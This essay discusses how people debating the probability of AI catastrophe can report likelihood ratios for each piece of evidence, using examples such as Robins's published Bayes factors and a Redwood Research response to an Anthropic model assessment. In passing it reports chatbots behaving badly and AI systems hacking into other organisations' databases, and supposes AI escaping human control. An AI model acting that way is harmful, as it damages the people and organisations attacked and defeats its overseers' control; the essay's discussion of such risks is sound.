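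An itemised report can still mislead if the items overlap. Suppose a method for controlling AI systems works much better than Ann's theory predicted, and she gives this result a likelihood ratio of 3 against the theory. Two closely related methods then also work well. Anyone who accepted the first result would have expected the other two, so those two should have ratios close to 1. If Ann gives each of them a 3, she will report a combined ratio of 27 for evidence that is worth little more than 3. She has to judge each item given the ones before it.

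Speakers often list their considerations without saying how much each one matters. *My AI vibes are shifting* goes through many changes in the outlook for AI and lowers its P(doom) from 5% to 1%, which implies a combined likelihood ratio of about 1/5. One reader replied that it wasn't clear why the considerations added up to that. Even rough ratios for each consideration would have shown this reader which ones lowered the estimate most.

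### When people disagree about shared evidence

Optimists and pessimists can sometimes agree on a likelihood ratio while disagreeing about the conclusion. Suppose two people are trying to open a combination lock that one thinks has three dials and the other thinks has ten. Both would say that learning the first digit makes them ten times as likely to guess the full combination, but only the one who thinks there are three dials expects to open the lock soon.

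In disputes about AI, people often disagree about the ratio too. Much of the evidence is public, but people who have seen it can still differ over how strongly it bears on the claim. Bentham's Bulldog wrote that existing AI models are "nice and friendly", and took this as a sign that ordinary training might be enough to make more powerful ones safe. Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this isn't what he observes, and listed chatbots that had behaved badly. He added that even if everything seemed fine, he wouldn't believe the models were aligned. He thinks they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. For Harms, then, friendly behaviour today is about as probable if future systems will be dangerous as if they will be safe, so its ratio is near 1. Discussing this evidence led to some progress. Bentham's Bulldog told Harms that the models weren't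 so much nice as not "agentic", meaning that they didn't act much on their own.

Two people can even disagree about whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* imagines an AI model that finds a large number of unknown security flaws. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it and raises their estimate. Another expects the discovery to lead to regulation and lowers theirs. The essay argues that such evidence makes estimates wander instead of converging, for far longer than any period that matters for policy. That seems too pessimistic, because the second person's reasoning includes a prediction. If several such discoveries don't lead to regulation, that person should stop lowering their estimate when another occurs.

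Exchanging numbers can't settle a disagreement of this kind, but giving a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence can show where the disagreement lies. If Ann and Bob have both read a paper, and Ann assigns it a ratio of 5 while Bob assigns it 1, they know to discuss that paper.

They can then ask each other for the two probabilities behind each ratio. Ann might say that results like the paper's have a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't, while Bob says 50% in both cases. They agree about the dangerous case but disagree about how often harmless systems would produce the same results, which researchers may be able to test.

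Itemised ratios can also reveal disagreement between people whose posteriors match. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would make it more dangerous. In a response published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the author accepted this conclusion, largely because of priors, but found much of the supporting evidence weak and warned that gaps in the argument might invalidate future assessments.

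Two people can reach similar probabilities while disagreeing about how strong the evidence is. Suppose both are 95% confident that a model is safe before they read an assessment. One thinks the assessment has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of safety and the other thinks 1.5, so they finish at 99.7% and 96.6%, close enough that they may see nothing to argue about. If they then start at 50% for a more worrying model and it passes the same assessment, they finish at 95% and 60%.

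Not everyone has seen the public evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a finding by Field (2025) that experts disagree about P(doom) partly because some know the main AI safety arguments better than others. Describing those arguments might bring some experts closer to agreement. But unfamiliarity can't explain most of the disagreement among participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, who spent eight weeks on the arguments and hardly changed their estimates.

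Stronger evidence would make these differences matter less. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk on the blog Planned Obsolescence, doesn't expect people ever to agree on subtle questions about priors. She values science because it lets them agree "about where the giant likelihood ratios lie". A likelihood ratio of about 7,500 would move a sceptic from 0.12% to 90%. The same evidence would move someone else from 20% to 99.95%, leaving the two within 10 percentage points of each other. Cotra doubts that the evidence about AI will become anywhere near as strong as the evidence that tobacco causes cancer, but she thinks researchers might still reach enough of a consensus to justify serious technical standards in time.

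### Ratios in recent writing about AI risk

Explicit likelihood ratios for an AI catastrophe seem rare in writing from 2025 and 2026. People still mostly publish bare posteriors, and now they collect them from language models too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same survey question about the risk. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly toward higher risk. A reader can't tell from the 10% what evidence it reflects. Since language models learn from human writing, they may largely be repeating human estimates, in which case it would be a mistake to count their answers as 241 new opinions.

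*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a likelihood ratio of 3,734:1 for survey evidence that an event at Harvard changed its audience's estimates of the risk. It reports other likelihood ratios too, but none for the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and someone who moved by that much treated what they had heard as evidence for a catastrophe with a ratio of only about 2.3:1. A careless reader could easily confuse the two ratios, so speakers need to say which two possibilities they are comparing.

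Robins made a more relevant attempt in June 2025. He assigned probabilities to a series of claims that might rule out a catastrophe, which gave him a P(doom) of about 37.5%. He then multiplied this by three "Bayes factors". The table shows how he later changed these factors, first during his debate with Shapira and then in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, where his starting figure had risen to 42.22%.

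| Consideration | Original factor | After the debate | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of doom have failed | 0.75 | 0.8 | Dropped |
| Superforecasters give low probabilities | 0.2 | 0.4 | Replaced by a weighted average |
| AI developers and top officials seem unworried | 0.6 | 0.7 | Dropped |
| **His P(doom)** | **3.38%** | **about 8%** | **17.42%** |

Because Robins had stated the factors separately, Shapira could challenge each one. For the first factor, he asked what people would see before an extinction in 2027. They would see that humanity had never gone extinct, just as they would if it were going to survive, so this observation has a likelihood ratio of 1. Robins agreed that he had been wrong to call it a Bayes factor, but he kept a weaker version. He had some reason to, because people would have survived and recorded disasters short of extinction, so failed predictions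 of those disasters are still informative.

On the second factor, Shapira mentioned Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group that he said had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%. On the third, he read out warnings from former US security officials. If Robins had said only "3%", Shapira would have had much more trouble finding these disagreements. This was one conversation with an unusually open-minded guest, so it doesn't show that itemised ratios usually change minds.

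Shapira also objected to the whole method, since the three factors might not be independent and might not be the only ones that matter. He suggested another, the several mass extinctions in Earth's history, and suspected that with more thought they could find others that would push the number back up. Robins's result matched his gut feeling of 3%. He took this as a sign that the factors described how he already thought, but he might also have chosen them to fit that feeling.

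By 2026, Robins had raised his likelihood ratio for the developers' and officials' earlier silence from 0.6 to 1, though the evidence was the same. He had decided that the silence was no evidence of safety, since people can miss a risk or see it and carry on anyway. For the superforecasters, he stopped using likelihood ratios and instead averaged their 0.88% with his own 42.22%, giving theirs a weight of 60%, which he admits is largely arbitrary.

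His update also shows that a single ratio can hide opposing changes. AI systems had recently hacked into other organisations' databases, which made him less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness and so more worried. But companies and governments had reacted strongly to incidents like these, which raised his probability that people would stop a dangerous AI in time from 20% to 30% and made him less worried. Someone who thought governments would soon lose interest could accept the first change and reject the second.

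### Objections to reporting ratios

Nobody can score a likelihood ratio directly, because only one of the two cases it compares will turn out to be real. People can partly test the probabilities behind the ratio if these are stated before the evidence arrives. Suppose Bob gives a catastrophe a probability of 1%. He thinks a certain warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. He should then give the warning sign a probability of 20.4%, and others can score that forecast along with many like it.

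But they would learn little about Bob's 60% from these scores. If he changed it to 90%, his likelihood ratio would rise from 3 to 4.5, while his forecast would rise only to 20.7%. The scores would mostly test what he expects to see if no catastrophe is coming. This is a serious limitation, though they would also learn little about his 1% from the scores.

People also make mistakes with ratios. Robins multiplied his probability by his Bayes factors when he should have multiplied his odds. With the correct arithmetic, his original factors would have taken him from 37.5% to 5.1% instead of 3.4%, and the revised ones to about 12% instead of 8%. Shapira, who urged him to think in odds, said that going from 3% to 8% was like going from 50% to more than 90%, "or something like that". The correct figure is 74%. If two people who enjoy this kind of reasoning make such errors, most people would probably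 do worse. Still, an outsider can find and correct Robins's error only because he published his factors.

A harder problem is that "catastrophe" covers many outcomes. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally includes human extinction, permanent loss of power over our future and the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability. A likelihood ratio for the whole category depends on how likely someone thinks each outcome is, as it did for the coin with three possible biases.

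Suppose researchers find a way to make AI systems reliably follow orders. Ann and Bob agree that the chance of this result was 20% if AI is going to escape human control, 80% if people are going to cause a catastrophe by misusing AI, and 60% if neither will happen. Bob thinks misuse is three times as likely as loss of control, and Ann thinks the reverse. (Bob's ratio is close to that of Bentham's Bulldog, who gives 8% for misuse and 2.6% for misalignment.)

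Bob thinks the result had a 65% chance if a catastrophe of one kind or the other is coming, so his likelihood ratio is 65/60, or about 1.1. Ann puts that chance at 35%, so her ratio is about 0.6. They agree on how likely the result was in each scenario, yet he reports weak evidence for a catastrophe and she reports evidence against one. They could avoid this by reporting all three probabilities, but with more scenarios there would soon be too many to report in a conversation.

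Some people who like Bayesian reasoning think disputants should first make sure they understand each other's hypotheses. To say how probable a paper would be if Ann were right, Bob has to imagine her version of the future in enough detail to predict what researchers would be finding today. This may be harder than summarising her arguments. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field's work suggests that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone in the first camp may be unable to say what someone in the second would expect to see. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen guesses that debates about AI would be more productive if people focused more explicitly on the concepts and framings they use.

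This is a good reason not to begin with likelihood ratios, but asking for one can expose the misunderstanding. If Bob can't say what he would expect to observe if Ann were right, they learn that they need to discuss her hypothesis before they discuss the paper.

Exchanging likelihood ratios also doesn't remove the need for trust. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* points out that people who share a prior about a claim may still disagree after exchanging likelihoods if they have different opinions of each other's rationality. When Ann says her private evidence has a ratio of 5, Bob may suspect she overrates it and count it as 2.

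### Should people just share the evidence?

If Ann showed Bob her evidence, he wouldn't have to rely on her judgment of it. Wei Dai, who explained Aumann's theorem in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, agreed with a reader who would usually rather learn what someone saw than hear their posterior or even their likelihood ratio. But he pointed out that nobody can share everything behind a belief. He suggested that people state their posteriors first and then exchange the most important evidence with whoever disagrees.

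Dai accepts that this approach would miss people who agree for different reasons, as Redwood's author and Anthropic did. The reader also worried that people who begin by announcing opposite conclusions may get frustrated and leave before they exchange any evidence, so it might be better for each to begin with their strongest evidence.

Rough ratios would help with either approach. If Ann and Bob each list their three strongest items and put a ratio beside each, they can skip the ones they agree about and spend their time on the paper that she rates at 5 and he rates at 1.
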